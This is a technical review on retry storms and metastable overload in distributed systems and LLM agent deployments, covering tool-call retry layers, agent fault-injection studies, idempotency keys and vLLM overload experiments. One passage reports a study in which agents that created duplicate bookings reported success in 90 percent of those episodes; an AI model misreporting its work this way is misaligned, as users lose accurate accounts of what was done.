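The incident at the gaming platform involved a cluster manager, a program that must keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server regularly sends the manager a heartbeat, a short message showing that the server is running. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive in time, the manager orders that server to sleep and wakes an idle one.

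Suppose that 20 servers share the traffic and five of them crash. The other 15 now have a third more work each, and some are too busy to send their heartbeats on time. If ten miss their heartbeats, the manager puts those ten to sleep and starts waking ten idle servers. A server goes to sleep almost at once but takes longer to wake, for instance because the platform has to set up virtual machines. In the meantime, the remaining five carry four times their usual load and miss heartbeats too. By the time the replacements are awake, those five are asleep, so the replacements are overloaded and the cycle repeats. At the gaming platform, it continued even after the crashed servers had recovered.

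Farahbakhsh and colleagues present this as a metastable failure that does not appear as overload, and neither queueing delays nor lost messages played a role. But the active servers missed their heartbeats because they were overloaded. The incident could fit the lower right cell of Huang and colleagues' table, where a crash cuts capacity and a loop keeps it low, so a definition based on overload need not exclude it. However, Huang and colleagues' classes would not explain why the number of servers kept rising and falling. An engineer can explain that only by knowing that one command takes effect faster than the other.

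The diagnosis suggests that the manager should leave a silent server running until the replacements are awake. This remedy requires neither more servers nor less traffic. Farahbakhsh and colleagues calculate that the manager must wait longer than the time a server needs to wake plus the heartbeat timeout before sending the sleep command. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the wait must exceed 70 seconds. The timeout is included because replacements ordered at different checks can become active as much as 10 seconds apart. They prove that this manager always recovers once the crashes have stopped, and the design does not depend on knowing that busy servers miss heartbeats. The proof uses a simplified model in which overload ends as soon as enough servers are active, whereas real servers may need time to catch up.

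### How much each account explains

*Modeling Metastability*, a 2025 workshop paper by Haeberlen and five co-authors, claims more broadly that earlier studies of load spikes, capacity losses and retry storms cover "at most a small part" of metastable behaviour. They base this on their experience with a very large system and give no count. Five of the six also wrote the 2026 preprint, so the workshop paper is not independent support for the causal account. The claim is compatible with the survey's finding that retries sustain over half of the published failures, because engineers inside a data centre see many oddities that never become public outages, and these may well have more varied causes. AWS's alternating health checks are at least one public example of oscillation from a different company.

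Haeberlen and his co-authors define metastability by comparing two copies of a system, one in its initial state and one in the state that a trigger has left behind. Both copies receive the same input. If some input makes their outputs differ infinitely often, the state after the trigger is metastable. The definition doesn't mention overload, and it covers systems that oscillate as well as systems that fail only after a particular pattern of requests. In one of their examples, an input of five units followed by one of four starts a runaway loop. Someone who tested that system only with large spikes could miss the loop.

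These examples are small models built for the purpose, and the definition is broad enough to include harmless behaviour. After a certain input, one of the models adds one unit to its output until another input resets it. The change lasts, but nothing gets worse. An engineer would still have to decide which lasting changes count as failures.

The definition does help answer whether operators can end a failure from outside. Haeberlen and his co-authors call a state strongly metastable if no change to later input, even stopping it entirely, can bring the system back. Load shedding can't end such a state, so operators have to change or restart the system itself. At Twitter, three rounds of load shedding failed and a restart worked. This is consistent with a strongly metastable state, but a deeper cut in traffic might also have been enough.

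The overload account and the causal account each help explain the EC2 failure. In terms of load and capacity, restarts emptied the queue and the limit on incoming work kept it from refilling. If AWS measured the rates, it could also use these terms to calculate how many leases the manager can re-establish before they expire. The potentials of Farahbakhsh and colleagues don't supply such a number, but an engineer who followed their account would look at how two sensible precautions worked against each other. Leases expire so that no server stays under an outdated claim, and the manager retries so that every server gets a lease. Together, these precautions filled the queue with work that the manager could not finish in time. A manager that took on only a few servers at once, and finished those before starting others, might have recovered with the same capacity and number of servers. AWS has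 not published enough detail about the manager to test this.

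## What agents do when a tool call fails

The software behind these outages retried by fixed rules, so an engineer could read all the code and work out the maximum number of attempts one request could cause. This is harder with an agent because several pieces of software can each repeat the same tool call, and one of them is a language model that makes a new decision about what to do after every failure.

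### Four layers that can repeat a call

Suppose an agent is planning a trip and calls a hotel search service, which doesn't answer. The client library, the code that manages the network connection, may resend the request automatically. If it still gets no answer, it returns an error to the tool wrapper, the function that turns the model's tool call into a network request. The wrapper may have its own retry rule and call the library again. If that fails too, the wrapper passes the error to the model, which may call the hotel search again. If the session ends without a result, the orchestrator, a program that hands out tasks to agents, may start the task over.

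These limits multiply, as in the earlier example of two servers in a row, so a limit of three can cause many more requests than the engineer who sets it might expect. If the library, the wrapper and the model each make up to three attempts, one search can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. An orchestrator that starts the task up to three times raises this to 81. Even with 27 attempts per call, the earlier bound guarantees safety only if the load is less than 1/27 of capacity, or about 3.7 percent.

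The service receives all 27 requests only if every attempt fails, because one success stops all the layers. If each attempt fails independently with the same probability, the average number of requests per call is:

| Attempts that fail | One layer, up to 3 attempts | Three layers, up to 27 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 |

The two extra layers add only about 14 percent to the load even when half of all attempts fail, but they multiply it by nine when every call times out.

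When the library retries a call, it sends an identical copy, whereas the model may reword the query or change an input. A server that puts original requests ahead of retries, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest, could treat the altered call as an original. A restart by the orchestrator wastes more work because it also repeats calls that succeeded. If a session fails at its eighth call, the restart resends the first seven to services that may have had nothing to do with the failure.

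Real agents don't necessarily retry at every layer. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a test system in which the language model's client retries up to five times when the model's server rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit. The tool wrapper retries a failed tool call at most once. These retries go to different servers, so their limits don't multiply. The figure of 27 is the maximum under an unlucky combination of settings, and how close an agent comes to it depends largely on the model.

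### Switching tools, retrying and giving up

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) measured what models do when a tool call fails. They built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and deliberately makes tool calls fail. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.) To get a realistic mix of faults, they classified problem reports from 1,774 open-source tool projects and injected faults in roughly the reported proportions. Most of the injected faults were plain error messages, and the rest included wrong answers, 30-second delays and calls that never returned.

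The experiment ran single agents on 25 tasks, three times for each combination of two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. Only one condition included faults, so 450 runs tested how agents respond to them. The models were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models from OpenAI. When a tool call failed, the frameworks passed the error to the model as text and let it decide what to do, rather than retrying automatically.

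For 1,302 failed calls, Iannillo and colleagues recorded what the agent did next:

| Framework | Called a different tool | Stopped calling tools and answered | Called the same tool again | Mean tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | 68% | 11% | 21% | 8.3 |
| LangChain | 33% | 44% | 24% | 2.5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 49% | 18% | 1.9 |
| All failed calls | 57% | 22% | 21% | |

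The bottom row mostly reflects MCP-Bench, whose agents made far more calls than those in the other two frameworks. MCP-Bench prompts the model for a new list of tool calls every round, so switching is the natural next step. The other two frameworks end a session as soon as the model writes text without a tool call, and their agents most often gave up. The share of retries was about a fifth in all three.

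The faults also did not significantly change the number of tool calls per run in any framework. This counts against the simplest explanation of how agents might cause a retry storm, which is that every failure leads to more calls. If the agents had always retried twice, as a program might, they would have made many more calls in the runs with faults.

The retry share gives a rough estimate of the amplification. If an agent repeats a failed call with a probability of 21 percent each time, one original call leads to at most 1 / (1 − 0.21), or about 1.27, attempts at the same tool on average. A service with such callers would recover from an overload at any load below 79 percent of capacity, compared with 33 percent for callers that always retry twice. A failed call was more than twice as likely to lead to a call to another tool as to a retry, so more of the load moves to other tools. This estimate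 does not cover what happens when many agents switch to the same alternative.

The 57 percent is an uncertain measure of how far the load moved. Most of the tasks needed several tools, so some of the switches may simply have been the next step of the plan. MCP-Bench also sends several planned calls at once, so the next call in the log may be one that the model had requested before it saw the error. To estimate how many switches were reactions to errors, one would have to compare how often agents change tools after failed calls and after successful ones.

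All the tools for each task also belonged to one MCP server, and in most runs a fault, once it started, affected every later call to any of them. An agent that switched tools was still calling the same server, so switching would not have relieved that server if it had been overloaded. The experiment shows that agents readily try something else, but not that they move their traffic to another provider.

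Of the 1,905 faults that MCP-Injector produced, 99.5 percent were permanent, meaning that the tool stayed broken for the rest of the run. An overloaded service still answers some calls, and an agent whose second attempt sometimes works may well retry more than a fifth of the time. The faults also followed a programmed schedule, so an agent's own calls could not make the tool any slower. The experiment therefore measured how agents react to failures, but not how their extra calls cause further failures in a retry storm.

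### The runs that kept retrying

Some agents retried more persistently than the averages suggest. In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, or about 8 percent, the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row. MCP-Bench accounted for 25 of these runs. The longest streak was 12 retries, on a scientific computing task. In another run of that task, the agent made 52 tool calls and used almost 108,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

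The models' written reasoning suggests why this happens. After an error, the larger model typically guessed that it had used the wrong inputs or format, then either repeated the call with a small change or tried a similar tool. In the traces that Iannillo and colleagues examined, it never worked out whether a fault was permanent or temporary. One agent, refused access by all three of its tools, wrote "maybe still can try?" and noted that it could stop, but continued until it ran out of turns. If a model mistakes an overload for a formatting error, it will send a corrected request immediately, when waiting would help more.

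The 120B model kept no larger a share of its normal score under faults than the 20B model did, and its retry series were slightly longer, averaging 4.5 calls against 3.9. The comparison covers only two models from one family, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either.

### Finding another route

Changing tools adds little work if the agent soon finds one that works. MCP-Injector couldn't test this, since in most runs the alternatives failed as well. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which a working alternative always exists, because every question has at least two solutions that share no functions. The benchmark has 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions, which the agent has to search for suitable ones. In the test condition, the benchmark disables the first suitable function the agent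 tries and returns a clear message that it is unavailable.

They tested five models, again one agent at a time:

| Model | Correct answers, no failures | Correct answers, first route disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Every model lost more than a third of its correct answers. In most of the failed runs, the model's search results never included the functions it needed. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen only the three relevant functions, disabling one of them did little harm. The main difficulty was therefore finding the alternative among thousands of functions.

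When an agent's first approach fails, it sends new queries to the search tool and may try functions that turn out to be useless, which adds traffic to the services involved. Runs that ended in a wrong answer took more turns than successful ones, so the extra effort often achieved nothing. Wang and colleagues counted an agent's turns but not the load on each service, so the amount of extra traffic is unknown.

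Wang and colleagues also gave agents only functions that couldn't answer the question, to see whether they would stop. Llama 3.3 often gave up early, but Qwen 2.5 usually went on until it reached the turn limit. Two models of similar size and ability can put very different loads on a service that can't help them. All five models tested are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because of their cost, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current agents. But the difference between Llama and Qwen is a reason to measure each new model's persistence instead of assuming it.

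### Agents without a stopping rule

Turn limits ended the longest of these runs. In MCP-Injector's tests, LangChain stopped an agent after about 12 rounds, and the other frameworks stopped one after 40. Some agent programs have no such limit.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or a tool repeatedly without an effective limit. Their scanner reported 74 suspected cases. Two of the researchers read the code for each, and the team confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects, or 0.7 percent of the projects searched. The true share is higher. Comparing the scanner with two general AI tools revealed seven more cases that it had missed.

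One confirmed case is a planner that asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and asks again until a reply parses. In another case, an assistant published by Nvidia responds to an empty answer from the model by adding the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again. Each round makes the conversation longer, so each call costs more than the last.

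Without a limit on attempts, no load is safe under the bound. However, most of these loops would burden the model's server rather than the tools. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 could run up model costs or tie up the model service, and that five could use up an outside tool's rate limit. Seventeen of the 68 were retry loops in the narrow sense.

A loop without a limit also isn't enough to cause a retry storm. The overload has to cause the kind of failure that the loop retries. The planner repeats its call because the model's reply is malformed, and a slow server doesn't make replies malformed. A program that retries after every kind of error would be dangerous, because timeouts would keep it running. Hou and colleagues analysed code, using GPT-5.5 to filter the candidates, but ran no agents, so they did not observe how any model behaves inside such a loop. They found missing limits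 in published projects, some from large companies, but did not measure how often the loops actually run out of control.

### When the first attempt may have worked

When a hotel booking times out, the agent can't tell whether it failed, went through or is still in progress. Retrying it may therefore leave the traveller with two rooms, whereas repeating a search only wastes capacity.

Before retrying, an agent can check whether the first request went through, for instance by listing the current bookings. Li (2026) tested this precaution in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. When the booking had gone through and a check would show it, leading models instructed to act exactly once created a duplicate in 0.5 percent of episodes. When the first request was still in progress, so that a check showed nothing yet, the same models created duplicates in 56 percent. In 90 percent of the episodes with a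 duplicate, the agent reported success.

Li also proves that checking before a retry cannot prevent every duplicate if there is no limit on how long a request may stay in progress. An agent that retries does so after some finite wait, and if the original request takes longer than that, both will go through. An overloaded service creates this situation because requests sit in its queue for a long time and then run. In the database example, the queue was 18 seconds long when the stall ended, and a caller that checked after one second would have found nothing. Each check is also a request, so agents that check add load too.

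The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't repeat the action. When Li offered a key on every write, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. The choice of agent framework made hardly any difference. Even with a key, repeated requests still reach the service and take up some capacity.

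Idempotency keys prevent duplicates only if every layer reuses the original key. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a tool wrapper that attaches a key to each request, checks the outcome, and retries only if the action has not taken effect. They tested it with single agents running Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on simulated tools and report significantly fewer duplicates at similar rates of success. The wrapper computes the key from the agent's identity, the action, its inputs and the current time slot. The wrapper's own retry carries the same key, but if the model calls the tool again in a later time slot, or an orchestrator restarts the task under a new agent, the key will differ and the service will treat the request as new.

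Whether a model retries or waits can also depend on small details of the prompt's wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) had models make a single decision after a timeout, on four simulated software tasks such as creating an issue in a bug tracker. In one study, the prompt included the original key, a statement that reusing it was safe, and a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the right key every time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". With the second label, Luna retried with the wrong key in 11 of the 40 decisions, which could have created duplicates.

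In a second study, more directly relevant to load, models with no key and only weak evidence about the first attempt could retry, stop, wait or leave the matter unresolved. By the published counts, Terra chose to retry in 93 percent of its decisions and GPT-5.4 in 76 percent. Both retried less often when "retry" was the first option listed. In almost all other cases they left the matter unresolved, so they rarely chose to wait, which would help an overloaded service most.

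These rates are far above the 21 percent from MCP-Injector. The models differ, and so do the agents' options. In RetryBench, agents had no other tool to switch to and could not finish the task from memory. How often an agent retries may therefore depend as much on its alternatives as on the model, and an agent with only one tool for a job could retry much more often than one with ten.

However, a model that declines to retry when asked once may still retry later in a long session. In a supporting test by Liu and colleagues, Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. They contrast this with Li's results for the same model in sessions of up to 40 tool calls, where it created duplicates in 65 percent of the episodes with a delayed first request. GPT-6 Astra did so in 25 percent. The tasks and settings differ between the two studies.

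### Failures that stay in the context

A retrying program usually starts each attempt from the same state, but an agent normally keeps the failed attempt in its context, the text that the model reads before its next action. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of how keeping the failed attempt could make later attempts worse.

In the model, a task consists of T tool calls, all of which have to succeed. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability e₀. If the attempt fails, the agent starts again with the failure in its context, and each call now fails with a higher probability e₁. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is p₀ = (1 − e₀)^T the first time and p₁ = (1 − e₁)^T every time after that. The chance of success within K attempts is then

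1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1).

Yang applies this model to published results for Verdent, a coding agent, on a set of real software bugs. Verdent solved 76.1 percent of the bugs on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. Three independent attempts should have solved 98.6 percent. To match the observed 81.2 percent, p₁, the success rate of an attempt after a failure, has to be only 11.3 percent. Assuming eight steps per task, the error rate per step rises about sevenfold after a failure, from 3.4 to 23.9 percent.

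Such an effect would increase the load considerably. Based on the fitted numbers, an agent that restarted until it succeeded would need an average of 1.3 attempts per task if it cleared its context each time, and 3.1 if it did not. With a limit of three attempts, the averages would be 1.30 and 1.45. A short tool outage could also keep the agent's error rate high within a session after the tool had recovered.

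The evidence for the sevenfold rise is weak. Yang chose p₁ to reproduce a single number, so the close fit is not evidence for it. A simpler explanation for the shortfall is that some bugs are harder than others. An agent that fails once has probably met a hard bug and is likely to fail on it again, whatever its context contains. Yang accepts this explanation for two other coding agents, which started every attempt afresh, so earlier failures could not have affected later attempts. They fell short of the prediction for independent attempts by 35 and 37 percentage points, twice as much as Verdent. Differences in difficulty could therefore account for all of Verdent's shortfall. The paper's formula for the best number of steps per attempt actually gives the worst number, because of a sign error in the proof.

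Yang ran no new tests on agents. A better experiment would rerun each failed task both with and without the earlier attempt in the context, so that difficulty is the same in both groups.

Clearing an agent's context before every retry, as Yang recommends, could add to the load on an overloaded service. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, some of the agents stopped calling a tool because they could see that it had rejected their earlier calls. One took its failed first lookup as a sign that it "maybe cannot use tools" and answered from memory. An agent with a cleared context would not know that the service was down and would call it again.

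## Retries in an overloaded language-model server

An agent can't replan when the failed call is the one to its own model. The surrounding program has to handle the failure without the model, usually by resending the call under fixed rules, as the railway app does. In November 2026, Zhang and Wang tested whether such retries can keep a model server overloaded after a surge in demand has ended.

### The surge and its arithmetic

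Their server ran vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. They used three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. A simulated client sent calls at a set rate, whether or not the server had answered earlier ones. If a call went unanswered for 120 seconds, the client paused for up to three seconds and sent it again, up to three times.

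Calls normally arrived at 0.6 times the server's capacity. For 107 seconds the rate rose to 2.7 times capacity, then returned to 0.6 for 720 seconds. When running Qwen2.5-7B, the server could complete about 2.8 calls a second, so normal demand was about 1.7 calls a second and the surge about 7.6.

During the surge, excess demand was 1.7 times capacity, which left a backlog of 1.7 × 107, or about 182 seconds of work. At normal demand, 40 percent of capacity is free, so the backlog should clear in 182 / 0.4 = 455 seconds. Without retries, service with Qwen2.5-7B recovered 480 to 540 seconds after the surge. By the same arithmetic, answers should come too late for about the first 155 seconds after the surge, while more than 120 seconds of work is waiting. Calls made in that period would be just over a fifth of those in the 720 seconds, and about a quarter failed in the experiment.

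Retries change the outcome because one call can become four attempts, which can raise the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. No retries can go out during the surge, because it is 13 seconds shorter than the timeout. They start after demand has returned to normal, when calls from the later part of the surge begin to time out. The retries keep the queue from draining, so calls that arrive after the surge time out as well. Each of those calls then adds a retry, which brings the load to at least 1.2, and further retries raise it to 1.8 and then 2.4.

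### What happened after the surge

For Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and Wang compared runs with and without retries, and with and without cancellation, in which the server stops working on a call once the client has given up:

| Client retries | Server cancels abandoned calls | Calls after the surge that got an answer | Recovery after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72–75% | 480–540 s |
| No | Yes | 89–91% | 360 s |
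| Yes | No | 0% | Not within 720 s |
| Yes | Yes | 13–15% | Not within 720 s |

The other two models also recovered in every run without retries and in no run with retries. When clients retried and the server did not cancel, no call that arrived after the surge got an answer on any of the three models. The server still completed work at 95 to 98 percent of capacity, but three quarters of the new work came from retries, and nothing finished in time for a client to use it. A load of 0.6 is well above the safe limit for three retries, which is 0.25 of capacity.

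Cancellation should free the server from work that nobody wants, and it did speed up recovery when clients didn't retry. When they did retry, it did not restore service in any run. Between 13 and 15 percent of calls got an answer, and most of those answers came after the 720 seconds were over. On the other two models, 28 to 38 percent of calls got an answer, but service still did not recover.

Cancellation also cut the server's throughput from almost full capacity to less than one percent of capacity, because the server abandoned nearly everything it started.

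### Why cancellation did not help

A language-model server first processes a call's whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time. To find out where the server's time went, Zhang and Wang traced calls to Qwen2.5-7B through vLLM's scheduler, which selects which waiting calls run next.

Every recorded cancellation came within half a second of the client giving up, but the retries began to run too late. A typical retry waited in the queue for almost two minutes and reached the processor less than half a second before its deadline. The server started on the prompt, the client gave up, and the server discarded the work. The client then sent the next retry to the back of the queue. About a quarter of the retries never reached the processor.

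The order of the queue explains this timing. Attempts arrive at 2.4 times capacity, so the server can complete fewer than half of them, and the rest time out in the queue. If the server takes calls in order of arrival, the wait grows to nearly 120 seconds, and by then every call at the front is about to expire. The measured queue length fits this explanation, at 98 to 99 percent of what it would have been if every attempt had waited the full 120 seconds. Zhang and Wang say only that the timing is consistent with such a loop.

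About 84 percent of the prompt tokens the server computed were for calls it later cancelled. More than half of that wasted work was in steps that vLLM had already sent to the processor and could not withdraw. Limiting each step to 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192 reduced that fraction to about a quarter. This raised the share of calls answered to between 22 and 24 percent, but service still did not recover. Faster cancellation would therefore probably not have been enough, since the retries would still have started too late.

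Retries also took as much computation as first attempts. vLLM has a prefix cache, which stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt so that later calls with the same beginning can reuse it. Each retry reused the computation for the 2,000 tokens that all the prompts shared, but nothing else from the previous attempt.

### A counter that missed the wasted work

Operators could easily overlook this waste. vLLM's documentation describes one counter as the total number of prompt tokens processed, but in the version that Zhang and Wang tested, the counter adds a prompt's tokens only when the server produces the first token of the answer. If the client gives up before then, the counter leaves out the work done on that prompt.

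With steps of 8,192 tokens, the counter missed about half of the prompt tokens computed during the 12-minute run, and 86 to 94 percent of those computed in the last four minutes. An operator who used this counter to decide when to add machines could conclude that the load had fallen when the server was busiest.

Another vLLM counter records the full length of each prompt when the server admits it to a batch. An operator can see the gap by comparing this counter with the prompt-token counter, without tracing. During the 720 seconds after the surge, the prompt-token counter rose by 63 to 68 percent less than the admission counter on Qwen2.5-7B, and by 21 to 48 percent less on the other models. None of the remedies in the experiment used the prompt-token counter, so the error did not affect the results.

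### How large the surge has to be

Zhang and Wang also varied the height of the surge, this time with retries on and cancellation off. The backlogs follow from the same arithmetic:

| Height of the surge | Work left at the end | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × capacity | 54 s | Recovered in 240 s | Recovered in 240 s | Recovered in 240 s |
| 2 × capacity | 107 s | Did not recover | Recovered in 540 s | Recovered in 480 s |
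| 2.7 × capacity | 182 s | Did not recover | Did not recover | Did not recover |

The outcome depended on how the backlog compared with the 120-second timeout. A 54-second backlog was too short to cause timeouts, so the clients' retry rule made no difference. A 182-second backlog was far too long for calls to finish in time. At 107 seconds, whether a call finished in time depended on how long the server took to generate the answer, and the models behaved differently. Each table entry is a single run, so the difference in behavior at twice capacity may not reflect a real difference between the models.

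Retries even helped somewhat near the boundary. After the surge of twice capacity, all later calls to Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B eventually got an answer when clients retried, compared with 97 to 98 percent when they did not. However, recovery took longer than the 360 seconds both models needed without retries.

A longer timeout therefore makes the loop harder to start. If clients wait 600 seconds, the loop would start only once the backlog reached about ten minutes, and a surge at 2.7 times capacity would have to last almost six minutes to create that backlog. With an eight-second timeout, the same surge would create a long enough backlog in about five seconds. Zhang and Wang cite a practitioner's load test of vLLM, also on an H100, in which clients gave up after eight seconds and their retries raised the load by 35 percent.

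### Which calls each remedy rescued

Zhang and Wang tested remedies with a proxy, a program that receives the clients' calls and forwards them to vLLM. Several remedies ended the overload, but they had different effects on the calls that arrived during the surge.

A retry budget limits retries to a share of first attempts, and here it refused about 94 percent of them. Request coalescing instead attaches a retry to the work already under way for the same call. The client receives the output produced so far and then the rest as it appears, while the server does the work only once. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

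| Remedy | Surge calls that got an answer | Later calls answered within 120 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51–53% | 0% |
| Retry budget | 51–54% | 78–82% |
| Retry budget with cancellation | 51–53% | 99% |
| Coalescing | 100% | 83–90% |
| Coalescing, with cancellation after 10 s | 100% | 89% |

The retry budget restored service for later calls but did not help those from the surge, about half of which got no answer, as with no remedy. Coalescing eventually answered every call, both during the surge and after it, but nearly half of the surge calls took more than 120 seconds to answer. The general pattern was the same on the other two models.

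Once the budget had stopped most retries, cancellation became useful again. The server could drop the abandoned calls from the surge without receiving new copies of them, and it answered almost every later call on time.

Cancellation and coalescing work against each other. If the server cancels a call as soon as the client times out, the retry has no running call to attach to. In two runs that combined coalescing with immediate cancellation, the proxy attached no retries and service did not recover. Delaying cancellation by ten seconds solved the problem because clients always retried sooner than that. However, the proxy never had to cancel anything in those runs, so they show that the delay protects coalescing, but not that it cleans up properly after clients who have left for good.

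A proxy that combines a retry budget with coalescing should look for running work first and count a retry against the budget only if it finds none. When the proxy applied the budget first, it refused more than 1,100 retries per run, over half of them while the original call was still running, and between 77 and 146 later calls per run never got an answer. Every call got an answer when the proxy looked for running work first.

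Limiting the queue gave mixed results. When vLLM itself refused calls beyond 100 in its queue, service recovered quickly. A queue of 100 is about 36 seconds of work, so any call that got a place had plenty of time. But only 41 percent of the surge calls got an answer, fewer than with no remedy. This is probably because refusals came back at once, so a client could use up all four attempts within seconds, while the surge was still filling the queue. With a limit of 338, almost exactly 120 seconds of work, service recovered in only one of two runs under each cancellation setting.

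A limit of 100 at the proxy, combined with cancellation, did not restore service while calls ran in order of arrival, even with a further check that refused calls likely to miss their deadline. Serving the newest calls first restored service, and about 93 percent of the surge calls got an answer, though many were late. In this order, new calls reach the processor with most of their 120 seconds left. A retry also counts as new when it arrives, which probably gave many of the surge calls another chance. Zhang and Wang note that Facebook's services switch to newest-first order when a queue forms, because whoever sent the oldest request may already have given up.

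Across all 137 runs, service recovered only when the proxy created new work for the server more slowly than the server could complete it. One run at 98 percent of capacity met this condition but did not recover. An operator should therefore monitor how much new work the retries create, since coalescing can restore service without reducing the number of attempts.

Agents have particular reason to prefer coalescing because a long task can continue after a late answer but may end without one. Zhang and Wang recommend coalescing wherever every call needs an answer, and refusing only retries that have nothing to attach to. But every attempt of a call must carry the same identifier and reach the proxy that holds the running work. The version of OpenAI's standard Python client they tested numbered its retries but did not send such an identifier automatically. Their proxy also matched calls by their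 full settings, so it could not have attached a retry that an agent program had changed.

### A similar result at Meta

Novotny, Szeto and colleagues at Meta (2026) found the same weakness in cancellation using different equipment. In *Cap-and-Track*, they sent a vLLM server about twice as many calls as it could complete. This was ordinary overload, because the excess demand never stopped. The server stayed fully busy, but goodput fell to zero once calls waited longer than their timeout.

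Novotny and colleagues then tried dropping each call that had already waited too long when its turn came. Goodput stayed at or near zero, presumably because the calls that passed this check had almost no time left. Cancelling calls while they were queued did not help either. Refusing calls on arrival restored goodput to at least 94 percent of the server's maximum.

Refusals do much less harm at Meta than in Zhang and Wang's experiment. A refused call goes back to a durable queue outside the server and waits there with no timeout running, so it isn't lost. The calls can wait because they analyse posts and videos in the background, and no user needs the result immediately. Novotny and colleagues have not used the system for agents.

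Meta's production data are consistent with this. Timeouts on one of its services came back twice before engineers limited how many calls each server accepted. After the servers began refusing calls, there were no timeouts for six days. The comparison was not controlled, so demand may have differed between the two periods.

### How far the experiment reaches

The simulated clients had a single timeout and a single retry rule, and the prompts were synthetic. The surge always lasted 107 seconds, and normal demand was always 0.6 times capacity. Zhang and Wang tested one version of vLLM on one type of processor, with no other servers to share the load. The results show that retries can keep a real model server overloaded, but the exact boundaries are specific to this setup.

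How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's model-serving systems between April and June 2025. Timeouts were the main cause of about a quarter of them. In one case, clients received timeout errors for long calls that the backend servers later completed. Retries would multiply this kind of abandoned work, but the paper does not report whether they kept any of the incidents going.

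The experiment also used no live agents. Every prompt was a single exchange, so the runs leave out long sessions, in which *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) reports that lost cache contents can also keep a server overloaded. The client sent new calls at the same rate however slow the server became, whereas agents that make one call at a time would slow down with it. If fewer than about 340 such agents shared the Qwen2.5-7B server, their calls could not fill the queue with 120 seconds of work, and the loop could not start unless capacity also fell. If each agent made several calls in parallel, fewer agents could fill the queue to that level.

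## Long agent sessions and the loss of the cache

When a server slows down, agents that make one call at a time send requests less often, but their sessions also stay open longer, and each open session needs memory. In November 2026, three research groups independently reported that this added demand for memory can keep a model server overloaded long after a surge, even without retries.

### How slow answers use up the cache

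A language model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's program resends the whole conversation each time, including every earlier action and tool result. Lu, Zhou and colleagues, in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, examined recordings of agents working on command-line tasks. The median prompt had 25,600 tokens, and 98 percent of all prompt tokens had already been in the previous call. The prefix cache saves the server from processing these tokens again. Kumar (2026) reports in *TurnCost* that 98.6 percent of input tokens in 600 public runs of coding agents came from such a cache.

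A cached conversation occupies the processor's memory even while its agent waits for a tool. When memory runs out, the server discards the conversations that have gone unused the longest. If an agent whose conversation was discarded makes another call, the server has to process the entire conversation again. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) measured the prompt processing time for a call in the middle of a session at about 0.15 seconds with the conversation in the cache and about two seconds without it.

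The number of open sessions depends on how fast the server answers. Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, states that the average number of sessions in a steady system is the rate at which they start multiplied by the time each stays open:

N = arrival rate × calls per session × (time between calls + response time).

In the main experiment by Huang and Liu, sessions start at a rate of 0.035 per second, or about one every 29 seconds. Each session makes 25 calls, with an average of five seconds between an answer and the next call. The cache holds 400,000 tokens and the average conversation has 21,600, so about 18 sessions fit. If the server answers in four seconds, about 8 sessions are open at a time. At 16 seconds, about 18 are open and the cache is full. At 30 seconds, about 31 would be open.

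Once the open sessions outgrow the cache, the server discards conversations before their agents return. Recomputing them makes every answer slower, which keeps sessions open longer. New sessions keep starting, because the people who start them don't know or don't care that the server is slow. The load is a closed loop within each session but an open loop between sessions, so it still has the uncontrolled source that Bronson and colleagues require for a metastable failure. In the database example, a cache that had lost its contents could not refill. Here the backlog also increases the amount of cache the server needs.

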